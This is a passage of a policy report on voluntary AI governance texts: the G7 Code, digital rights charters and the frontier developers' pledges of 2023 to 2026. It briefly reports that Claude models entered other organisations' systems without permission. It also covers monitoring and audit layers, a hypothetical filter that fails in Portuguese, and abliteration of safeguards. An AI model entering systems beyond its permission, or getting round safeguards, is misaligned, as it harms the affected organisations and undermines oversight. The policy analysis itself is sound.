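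Under **action 6**, which covers security, developers should keep model weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access, assess their cybersecurity risks, manage vulnerabilities and run a programme to detect insider threats. Outsiders can verify almost none of this, and some of the secrecy is justified because a detailed public account of the defences would help thieves. A publicly known theft may reveal weak security, but the absence of one is little evidence that security is strong. The action addresses "unsanctioned release", so a company that deliberately publishes its weights does not breach it.

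The other five actions have less to do with the practices that this report follows:

| Action | What the developer would do | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Content authentication | Mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and try to offer a tool that detects it | Largely, by generating content and checking it |
| 8. Safety research | Give priority to research and investment that reduce risks | Partly: papers are public, but budgets often are not |
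| 9. Global challenges | Give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education | Hardly, since almost any general-purpose model might help |
| 10. Technical standards | Help to write international standards and use them where appropriate | Partly, from membership lists and certificates |
| 11. Data and intellectual property | Manage data quality and protect personal data and copyright | Rarely, without access to the training data |

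### Two readings of action 1

Corvane, the invented developer from the first section, is about to release another model and wants to follow action 1, but its lawyers and its safety team interpret the action's wording differently.

| Wording in the Code | Minimal reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| "independent external testing" | One contractor spends two days with the finished chatbot | Several outside teams spend weeks with the model, including a version without safeguards |
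| "several checkpoints" | A brief check late in training, another just before launch and a third a month afterwards | Full tests at set points in training, before launch and after every major update |
| Attention to the seven risks "as appropriate" | Tests for hacking, and a memo on why the other six matter less | Tests for all seven |
| "appropriate mitigation" | A filter that blocks the prompts the testers used | A repair of the underlying weakness, followed by a fresh attempt to break it |
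| No "unreasonable risks" | Managers decide that the remaining risk is reasonable | Corvane sets a limit in advance and delays the launch if the model exceeds it |

The lawyers' version might take three people two weeks, while the safety team's might delay the launch by months. Corvane could adopt either and truthfully announce that it follows action 1, so a statement that a company follows the Code reveals very little about how well it tests. Corvane would still fall short on both readings if it used no outside testers or tested only after launch.

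### What the Code leaves out

The Code contains no numerical risk thresholds and does not ask companies to set their own, whereas the later Seoul pledge did. Instead, it describes risks as "unreasonable", "substantial" or "systemic".

There is no clear duty to stop, either. The closest thing is the preamble's statement that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that, among other things, "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 doesn't explain how large a risk must be to count as substantial, or who decides. Action 3 mentions red-teaming to judge whether a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage", but doesn't state that a model that fails should stay in development.

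The Code provides for outsiders to test models, but not for anyone to verify that companies follow it. Its preamble encourages companies to assess themselves. The G7 governments promised only to develop proposals for monitoring tools that would "help organizations stay accountable". This led to the 2025 OECD questionnaire, in which companies describe their own practices.

The Code also has no list of signatories. Companies could express support however they liked. Inflection AI, for example, published *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* on its own website, and wrote that the Code built on existing commitments such as the White House pledges of July 2023. In December the ministers planned a website that would list the organisations committed to the Code. The lack of signatories makes compliance harder to study, because nobody can calculate what share of the committed companies complied,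 or compare them with companies that didn't commit.

### The argument over flexibility

The drafters needed wording that governments with very different plans for regulating AI could accept. The EU was negotiating a binding law, while Japan and the United States took a more hands-off approach, as Foo (2023) reported for Reuters. In their September statement, the ministers expected some members to apply the principles through law and others through voluntary commitments. A duty to stop would probably have forced them to settle that disagreement first.

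The ministers also argued that rules have to adapt as the technology and its risks change, and the G7 calls both texts living documents. This is a decent argument against fixed thresholds, since a list of dangerous test scores from October 2023 might have been useless within two years. It is weaker for the other gaps, because a deadline for reporting incidents or a list of committed companies would not go out of date when models improve. The politics of reaching agreement explain those omissions better.

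*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the open-ended design of the OECD's questionnaire let very different organisations take part, though it made their answers hard to compare.

In *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells objects that the G7 calls for measures in proportion to risk but gives no method for assessing risks or sorting them into levels. He also objects that existing legal duties are presented as requests. Action 11 ends with a reminder that organisations should comply with applicable law, which he thinks should have been the starting point. He does see value in the more specific parts of the Code, such as the list of risks and the contents of transparency reports.

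Both sides can cite the Code's compatibility with national rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa find the Code highly compatible with G7 members' AI rules and argue that this spares companies from paying for compliance twice. Sanchez-Graells notes that the EU and the UK both supported the texts while taking nearly opposite approaches to regulation, and he suspects they could do so because the texts leave so much open. His suspicion seems right, at least about safety practices, and a text this loose would be compatible with most national rules whether or not it had influenced them.

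Other critics want enforcement. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* notes that the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Non-compliance meant blacklisting in the financial markets, so the standards were not voluntary in practice. The comparison is useful, but a blacklist requires someone to check who complies, and the G7 assigned nobody to do this for the Code. Da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, suggest that governments could make companies report on their risk management, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding.

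Much of the case for the Code rested on its being an interim measure. Foo quotes the European Commission's Vera Jourova as expecting a code of conduct to act as a bridge until regulation was in place, and the G7 asks organisations to follow the Code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. The EU later passed its AI Act. But Japan, which had led the process, enacted an AI Promotion Act that avoids direct penalties, according to NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, and still relies on non-binding guidelines.

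## National charters of digital rights

Digital rights charters declare people's rights in digital life. Most cover much more than AI, including internet access, privacy, free expression, the protection of children and who inherits a dead person's online accounts. Spain, South Korea and Mexico have national charters, the United States published one specifically about automated systems, and the EU has a regional declaration. These five are not legally binding, but Portugal's charter is a statute, so it shows what changes when a parliament makes such a text binding.

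### The idea of digital constitutionalism

Constitutions traditionally protect people from their governments. But technology companies now also decide who may speak to a large audience, who sees what, and which applicants an employer considers. Digital constitutionalism seeks to extend constitutional ideas, mainly basic rights and limits on power, to this setting. *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights*, a scholarly chapter on where such rights come from, describes the aim of digital constitutionalism as a framework for protecting human rights and balancing powers.

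Campaigners and academics began drafting digital rights charters before governments did. They raised the issue of human rights on the internet at a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005, and by 2011 a coalition of them had finished a Charter of Human Rights and Principles for the Internet. Its only new right was access to the internet, and the rest were adapted from existing UN treaties. Later proposals went further. In 2016, a group of mainly German experts drafted a charter for the EU that would have bound internet platforms as well as states and let people demand human review of automated decisions. In 2021, the lawyer and novelist Ferdinand von Schirach proposed six new rights, including one to transparent and fair algorithms, and gained more than 270,000 supporters. The EU is not known to have responded directly to either proposal.

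Critics have long worried that such charters weaken the word "right" by applying it to everything. The legal scholar Philip Alston suggested in 1984 that a new human right should, among other things, be precise enough to produce identifiable rights and obligations. *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights* adds that most experts expect an individual to be able to enforce a human right, and that anything less is better called a principle. By that standard, the non-binding charters mostly contain principles.

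Judges have derived two enforceable digital rights from law that was already binding. Germany's Constitutional Court derived a right to control one's personal information in 1983, and the "right to be forgotten" entered EU data protection law after a judgment of the European Court of Justice. A charter may help judges derive such rights, but they can also do so without one.

### Who holds the rights and who owes the duties

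The Spanish government's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021) has no legal force, as its introduction states. It sets out how existing fundamental rights apply to digital life, without trying to create new ones, and offers public authorities a frame of reference. According to a footnote, the expert group behind the text did not agree on all of it.

Under section XXV, on AI, people may ask for human intervention and may contest automated decisions that affect them or their property. The section also calls for transparency, auditability, explainability, traceability and human supervision, but does not specify who must provide them. The duties of public bodies are much clearer. For example, if a program recommends refusing someone a housing benefit, the claimant should learn under section XVIII what data the program used, its margin of error and whether it decides or only advises, and should receive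 reasons in ordinary language. If the official rejects the recommendation, the claimant is entitled to reasons for that too.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT published its Digital Bill of Rights in September 2023. The rights belong to "every individual", but most of the 28 articles are in the passive voice and do not say who owes the duty. For example, people "shall be protected from unjust discrimination and bias". The articles never mention AI by name. The ministry's *Digital Bill of Rights* commentary (2024) adds some detail, explaining under Article 17, on ethical development, that developers and service providers should follow whatever standards are set.

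The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, is the only one of the non-binding texts that consistently addresses the designers and developers of automated systems, along with the organisations that use them. It covers systems that could meaningfully affect the American public's rights, opportunities or access to important services. The EU declaration is a series of commitments that the EU's three main institutions make themselves. The Council of the EU's *European declaration on digital rights and principles* page describes it as a framework that the EU and its member states agree to uphold, so it addresses companies at most indirectly.

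Mexico's charter has the narrowest official audience. The council of the National Transparency System, a network of bodies responsible for access to information and data protection, adopted it in October 2023, according to *Política Nacional de Datos Abiertos y Carta de Derechos Entorno Digital*, a legal bulletin from Ibero, a Mexican university. The charter is addressed to that network as a code of good practice, but the OECD's policy database entry, *Bill of Rights of the Person in the Digital Environment* (2025), reports that the network's lead institute, INAI, expected developers to explain how their systems work and which factors they consider.

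The texts differ a good deal in what they promise people who are affected by AI:

| Text | Non-discrimination | Explanation | Human review | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (2021) | In decisions, data use and processes | Explainability in general, and clear reasons from public bodies | A right to request it and to contest decisions | Reliability and avoidance of harm |
| United States (2022) | Testing and design to prevent it | Notice and a plain explanation | A human alternative where appropriate | Testing before deployment, and monitoring |
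| EU (2022) | Suitable datasets | Transparency about the use of AI | Human supervision of outcomes that affect safety or rights | Safeguards to keep AI systems safe |
| South Korea (2023) | Protection from bias caused by digital technology | None, but information about digital risks should be public | None, but people may demand non-digital public services | Reliable technology and management of risks |
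| Mexico (2023) | Protection from bias and discrimination | Information about AI decisions and who is responsible | Not among the listed rights | Prevention and elimination of risks to people |
| Portugal (2021, binding) | Processes to prevent it | Notice of significant algorithmic decisions | A right to challenge them, as the law provides | Security, balanced against other principles |

Portugal's charter is no more precise about AI than Spain's, but it is a statute, so people have more legal grounds to use or challenge it. The clearest example concerns disinformation rather than AI. The original statute gave Portugal's media regulator a role in handling complaints about false information. The president and the ombudsman asked the Constitutional Court to review that article, and parliament repealed most of it in 2022. A non-binding charter would not need such a challenge, because officials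 can't use it to restrict anyone.

### Frontier risks are almost entirely missing

None of the six texts has a provision on models that could help someone build a weapon, AI systems that escape human control, or the theft of model weights. Some of their general language could be stretched to cover these risks, but only to a limited extent.

Section VI of Spain's charter gives people a right to adequate security in the systems that they use or that process their data. Thieves might copy the weights of a model built by Corvane, the invented developer from earlier sections, without touching its customers' data or interrupting its service. The theft could be extremely dangerous, but it would be hard to say whose right under section VI Corvane had failed to respect.

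Article 18 of South Korea's charter looks more promising because it calls for people to prevent and manage "digital risks". The ministry's commentary gives fires at data centres, hacking, and accidents involving self-driving cars or robots as examples, and cites a 2021 cyberattack that shut down an American fuel pipeline. As an example of acting on the article, the government said it had extended disaster-management duties to seven large online service companies, such as Naver, and eight data centre operators. These measures are sensible, but they would not lead developers to test whether a language model can design a pathogen.

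The Blueprint comes closest to a frontier safety practice. It calls for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and continued monitoring, and it says that the right outcome may be not to deploy a system at all. It was published nine months before the first companies pledged to the White House that they would test their models. But its tests are meant to show whether a system is safe and effective in its intended use. They would look for problems such as a hiring tool that treats some applicants unfairly or a medical model that misses diagnoses. A frontier model can pass every test of this kind and still be dangerous if someone deliberately misuses it.

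The publication dates explain some of the omissions. Spain published its charter in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, when few governments were thinking about dangerous capabilities. But the South Korean ministry published its charter ten months after ChatGPT's release and five weeks before the first international AI Safety Summit. A better explanation is that rights charters start from the mistreatment of a particular person, such as a rejected applicant or a monitored worker. Before a catastrophe, everyone bears a small share of the risk, but no particular person has been mistreated or has a decision to appeal.

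Non-binding texts can cover risks that digital rights charters usually leave out. Several South Korean ministries issued the non-binding *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* in August 2026. Its explanatory notes mention AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks, and systems that deceive people, evade human control or copy themselves. Under the notes, suppliers should check for misuse that could cause large-scale harm, starting in development. The ministries add that the notes should not be read as creating new duties.

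### How Spanish law used the Charter

Spain's government intended the Charter to guide future laws and policies, according to a press release from the prime minister's office (La Moncloa), *The Government adopts the Digital Rights Charter to articulate a reference framework* (2021). Adopting it also met a milestone in Spain's post-pandemic recovery plan, so the government had a practical reason to finish the text whether or not it influenced later laws and policies.

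Spain's 2022 law on equal treatment names the country's Charter of Digital Rights in its article on AI. Public authorities are to favour mechanisms that make the algorithms they use in decisions less biased, more transparent and more accountable, within the framework of the Charter, the national AI strategy and European initiatives. This is the best evidence that the non-binding Charter entered Spanish legislation. The duty is weak, because authorities only have to "favour" such mechanisms, and only where technically feasible. Companies are also to promote ethical and trustworthy AI, but the law does not specify what a developer would have to do.

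Spain's Charter repeats some earlier binding law, and anyone who compared the texts without checking the dates could easily conclude that the Charter had influenced the law. In section XIX, the government wrote that workers' representatives should learn the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions. A decree-law of May 2021, best known for its rules on delivery riders, had already given employers this duty in almost exactly the same words, two months before the government adopted the Charter. The government partly acknowledged its reliance on earlier law in the Charter's introduction, which lists laws on data protection and remote work as its basis.

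Courts can use the Charter to help interpret the law, but they can't base an order on it alone. In September 2025, for example, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the campaign group Civio the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for discounted electricity. The order fits the Charter well, because section XVIII envisages a law on access to source code. But the judges relied on the constitutional and statutory right to public information, which doesn't depend on the Charter.

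Charters may also have influence through legal training. *La Carta de Derechos Digitales* (Cotino Hueso, 2024) is a distance-learning unit that goes through the Charter section by section, including its AI provisions. Cotino Hueso became head of Spain's data protection agency a year later. A regulator may read an ambiguous rule in light of a charter he knows well, though this would be very difficult to prove for any particular decision.

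### South Korea's charter and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's government wanted its charter to be a foundation for future digital legislation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MSIT Digital Rights Charter*. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) says in its commentary that the president told his cabinet to base AI and digital policy on the charter. By the end of 2023, the ministry had used it to organise a review of 52 policy issues across 26 government bodies, although much of the review described things the government was already doing.

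In October 2023, Lee reported in *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard* that the ministry planned to form a team to propose bills on AI regulation and ethics. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it came into force in January 2026. It is doubtful that the Act grew out of the charter, because a parliamentary panel had already merged several AI bills into one in February 2023, seven months before the charter appeared. *South Korea*, a legal briefing on the charter by Park, Chae and Mok, described the merged bill as one of several efforts to make the charter's principles concrete, but noted that the bill didn't cover all of them and that critics thought it put the growth of the AI industry ahead of citizens' rights.

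The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024, and the new Assembly started again. The final Act includes provisions that have no counterpart in the charter's 28 articles. Under the Act, people affected by AI should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind its results, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Operators of AI in sensitive areas such as health care must provide for human oversight, and developers of the largest models have safety duties.

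The charter may have made it easier to pass an AI law of some kind, by showing that the government wanted one and by bringing companies, students and disability groups into the discussion. It probably contributed little to the law's content. Park and colleagues thought that the government then preferred self-regulation to strong state control, and saw a robust AI industry as the way to realise the charter's values.

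The charter also seems to have lost much of its standing. The ministries' 2026 Ethics Principles, which derive their authority from Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, do not mention the Digital Bill of Rights in their preface or principles. The charter was closely associated with President Yoon Suk Yeol, who lost office in April 2025, so a new government had little reason to cite it. The statute came before the Ethics Principles and provided for them, whereas soft law is usually described as starting with a declaration that a statute later makes binding. The Ethics Principles also cover frontier risks in more detail than the charter did.

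### Washington, Mexico City and Ottawa

The Blueprint was also closely tied to the administration that issued it. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* reports that the Trump administration removed it from the White House website in January 2025. Because the document was non-binding, officials didn't have to repeal it. Six months later, the administration published an AI Action Plan. According to lawyers cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025), the plan did not mention discrimination or other legal problems that arise from AI at work. The Blueprint is now only of historical interest at the federal level.

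The Blueprint has lasted better in the states. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* credits it with a "profound influence" on many state and local laws and guidelines. That is a strong claim, and the page supports state AI legislation, but Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, makes it plausible. The law is built around "algorithmic discrimination", one of the Blueprint's five headings, and requires organisations to give people notice, reasons for an adverse decision and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Colorado's legislators could have found similar ideas in European law, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they drew on the Blueprint. Either way, the law covers decisions on jobs, loans and housing, and a developer could comply with it without testing for any catastrophic risk.

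Mexico's charter has mostly been used for public education. TECDMX's *Derechos Humanos Digitales* (2023), a leaflet from the gender committee of Mexico City's electoral tribunal, recommends it as further reading. Yucatán Ahora, a local news site, reports that the state's transparency institute had the charter translated into Maya. Neither use puts pressure on frontier developers. Mexico abolished INAI, the charter's sponsor, in March 2025. The OECD's database entry, updated that July, still listed INAI as the responsible organisation and the charter as active.

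Canada tried and failed to turn its digital charter into law. The government published the Digital Charter in 2019, with ten principles ranging from universal access to real accountability. In 2022, it introduced a Digital Charter Implementation Act, which included a new AI statute with duties for companies and penalties for breaking them. The bill took its name and much of its justification from the charter, but it lacked the votes and parliamentary time to pass, and it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

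### The European Declaration and the AI Act

Among digital rights charters, the *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles* (2022) has the firmest documented link to a major AI law. It places the EU institutions' commitments within the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is binding. Two years later, legislators wrote in the AI Act's introductory recitals that the rules for high-risk systems should take the Declaration into account. Recitals are not binding themselves, but courts use them to interpret the binding articles.

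The AI Act did not originate with the Declaration, however. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, well over a year before the institutions signed the Declaration, and the proposal already contained rules on data quality, transparency and human oversight. The two texts developed together, and many of the same institutions worked on both. The recital is also about high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment or policing. Legislators added the Act's obligations for the most powerful general-purpose models later, in response to different concerns.

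### Whether any of this reaches a frontier developer

No frontier safety framework is known to cite any of these charters, though nobody seems to have searched the frameworks systematically for such citations. There are probably few, because the charters contain almost nothing for a framework to cite.

The nearest thing to uptake is a Microsoft (2024) white paper on AI in Korea, whose title includes the phrase "new digital order", which the Korean government had used for the project that produced its charter. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that helps university students learn English. A company that wants to influence a government has good reason to borrow its slogan, and doing so is not evidence of how the company tests its models.

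The May 2024 AI summit in Seoul is a better test, because it was the one place where a digital rights charter had an active sponsor. South Korea's science minister planned to promote the charter at the summit, which his country co-hosted. The safety commitments that developers signed there cover risk thresholds, model security and when to halt development, none of which comes from the charter.

Rights texts can also influence developers through the principles they use to train models. When Anthropic published the principles behind its Claude models in 2023, it listed the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights among its sources. The Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted as a resolution in 1948, is also non-binding. Anthropic chose it because it is widely accepted and describes how people should be treated, which helps in deciding how a chatbot should answer. A national charter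 could in principle serve the same purpose. It would then affect the model's values and how it answers users more than the company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

People who take the charters seriously usually expect them to work more slowly. Perry, Adan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Digital Rights in 2025*, argue that strong digital rights frameworks are essential to public trust, fair access and effective regulation. On this view, legislators learn from a charter which questions to ask, and developers feel the effects years later, through law. The Spanish equality law and the recital in the EU's AI Act show that this happens, but both concern how automated systems treat individuals. It is reasonable to claim that charters set the terms of later law on discrimination, explanation and appeals, though there is little evidence that they do so for frontier safety.

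Rights charters and frontier safety documents both use the term "human oversight", but they can mean different things by it. In a charter, it usually means that a person can overturn a machine's decision about a loan or a benefit. In frontier safety, it means that people can still monitor, correct and shut down a system that may be trying to prevent them from doing so. A bank could have an excellent appeals process for its customers while running an AI agent that nobody at the bank knows how to stop. Legislators who take the phrase from a charter and assume it covers both problems may believe they have dealt with loss of control when they have only given people a right of appeal.

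## Pledges that frontier developers sign themselves

No company signed the Hiroshima Code, so a developer that ignores it breaks no promise. A company pledge, by contrast, lists its signatories. Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, signs a pledge to test its models for help with biological weapons before release. A journalist can then ask Corvane for the results on launch day. Corvane can't claim that the pledge was meant for other developers, though it may refuse to answer or argue that the new model is too small to be covered.

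A signed pledge also has a specific date and wording, so researchers can compare what a company did before and after it signed. Comparisons with companies that did not sign are less reliable, because companies that volunteer for a safety pledge may already have been more careful.

A pledge does not by itself give anyone a right to sue, and the company that signed it may change greatly. Inflection AI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff, so few people remained to carry out the Seoul pledge when Inflection signed it that May.

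### The eight White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies undertook to:

1. test models before release, using staff and outside experts, for misuse, harm to society and national security risks such as biological weapons and hacking
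2. share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with governments and one another, through a forum that they set up or join
3. protect unreleased model weights, for instance by limiting access to staff who need it
4. give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws
5. develop ways for people to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, such as watermarks
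6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and appropriate uses of significant new models
7. give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
8. build advanced systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change

A company could clearly break its promises to test before release or publish reports, but the last two promises would be quite difficult to break.

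The commitments do not cover what happens after a bad test result. A developer could discover that its model gives real help with a biological weapon, describe this in its public report and still release the model without breaking its promises to test and report.

Their scope is also odd, because the commitments about particular models cover only generative models that are more powerful overall than the industry frontier. The drafters' examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the commitments did not require a company to test a new model exactly as capable as GPT-4. The drafters also left it unclear whether the frontier moves. If it stays where it was in 2023, the commitments cover every leading model released since. If it moves, they cover only models more powerful than any already on the market, and would rarely apply to signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce.

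None of the eight commitments has a deadline. The companies said they intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so a signatory would struggle to argue that its promises have lapsed at the national level. But the officials who collected the signatures have left office, and their successors have negotiated their own pledge.

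### Seoul and New Delhi

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments pledges to assess its frontier models, set risk thresholds, explain how it will keep its models below them, and state what it will do if a model reaches one.

Corvane might decide that it can't tolerate a model that gives a biology student much more help in making a pathogen than a search engine does. If its new model crosses that threshold in testing, Corvane can add safeguards and test again, and it can carry on if the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard works, the company has promised not to deploy the model or develop it further. This promise is much more demanding than any that companies made to the White House in 2023, because keeping it could mean giving up the model.

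Corvane still sets its own threshold. The signatories agreed that thresholds should reflect input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and that each company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. These conditions make an unreasonable threshold more embarrassing to publish, but Corvane could still loosen a threshold the week before launch without breaking the pledge.

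Sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese, while the White House commitments have no Chinese signatories. The pledge set one deadline: signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

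The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Companies promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also promised to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. This testing could improve safety, since safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in other languages, but its aim was to make AI work well for more people. The companies promised nothing new about thresholds, stopping or outside review.

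### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission by September 2026, along with testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

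On 29 September President Trump met technology executives at the White House and afterwards posted a two-page document with their signatures. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the companies' promises are not specifically about superhuman machines.

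Mascellino describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
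2. **An internal team** checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

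Banks use a similar layout. They separate the staff who take risks from the staff who check them and from the auditors who review those checks, so that nobody has to report only on their own work.

At Corvane, the control might be a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens. The internal team confirms that the filter is running. The auditor discovers that it fails when someone asks in Portuguese and reports this to the board committee, which tells managers to fix it. This is a real improvement on the 2023 commitments, under which Corvane could have invited outsiders to test its model and then ignored their findings. But the four layers include no threshold for intolerable risk, no commitment to withhold the model until the filter is fixed, and no provision for publishing the auditor's findings.

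The auditors and board committees also have limited independence. According to Zuckerberg, the executives drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they will have a large say in what the auditors expect of them. A board committee's independence is limited at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

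Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, and that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the meeting. OpenAI did this before it signed, and the halt was more drastic than anything in the four layers.

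Reactions were mixed, even among the signatories. Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the summer's hacking incidents.

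### The deadlines of December and January

The September text had no dates. Trump had talked of about ten people who would "watch over the whole enterprise", but the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ended up negotiating the timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what the White House announced on 3 December:

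| Deadline | What each of the six companies will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying |

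SpaceX appears among the six because it now owns xAI.

These dates make the Joint Commitment easier to check than most pledges, because they set specific tests, such as whether a company has an auditor under contract on January 1. The roadmap should be the easiest part for outsiders to check, because each company has to announce it. The internal standards will be harder to see, and a company that only "aims" to hold a board meeting can miss the date without strictly breaking its commitment.

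The deadlines are in a slightly odd order. If Corvane had signed, it would have had to hire an auditor by the end of December but would not have needed minimum standards for its controls until the end of January, so the auditor could have spent the first month with no agreed standard to audit against. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive its first report in 2028 and still meet both deadlines.

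LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing one. The task force is temporary. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October with a 120-day window for its work. That window closes in mid-February, about two weeks after the last deadline. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks in three areas, including model control and accountability. The report might give the auditors a firmer basis for their work.

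### What "morally binding" adds

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", while House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary. Johnson's description is legally accurate, because the accord is soft law and creates no legal duty or penalty. Adding a date to a promise makes it more precise but not more binding.

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Agencies have to follow that order, but the accord, which covers how to make the technology safe, is unenforceable.

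A moral obligation still carries some weight. Diplomats call agreements like the Helsinki Final Act "politically binding", meaning that a government that breaks one can't dismiss complaints as interference. Similarly, a company that accepts a moral obligation can no longer claim that the text was only advice. Somebody still has to notice the breach and complain. Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other", and rivals do have a motive to do so. But Google can't see whether OpenAI's filters work or what OpenAI's auditor told its board unless OpenAI shares that information.

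Trump also argued that the companies would behave because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. That may well be true, but they would have the same incentive without signing a pledge.

Statutes can still apply to a company that has signed a pledge. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face hack, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke California's computer fraud statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. The legal duty would then come from consumer protection law, and the accord would serve as evidence. Trump does not seem to have had FTC enforcement in mind. Duball notes that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the FTC.

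### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* in Paris (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Several of the companies are not frontier developers. Synthesia, for example, makes AI video presenters.

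All the signatories commit to working on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. This would help readers compare models, which they can rarely do now because developers describe their tests so differently. But the signatories have not chosen the format or set a date, and each will presumably judge for itself which findings are too sensitive to publish.

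As in the UN resolutions, the verbs differ in strength. Developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to supporting tests by qualified independent evaluators, where appropriate and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives one outside group a week of access may therefore not have to change anything. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards, including by abliteration (editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests).

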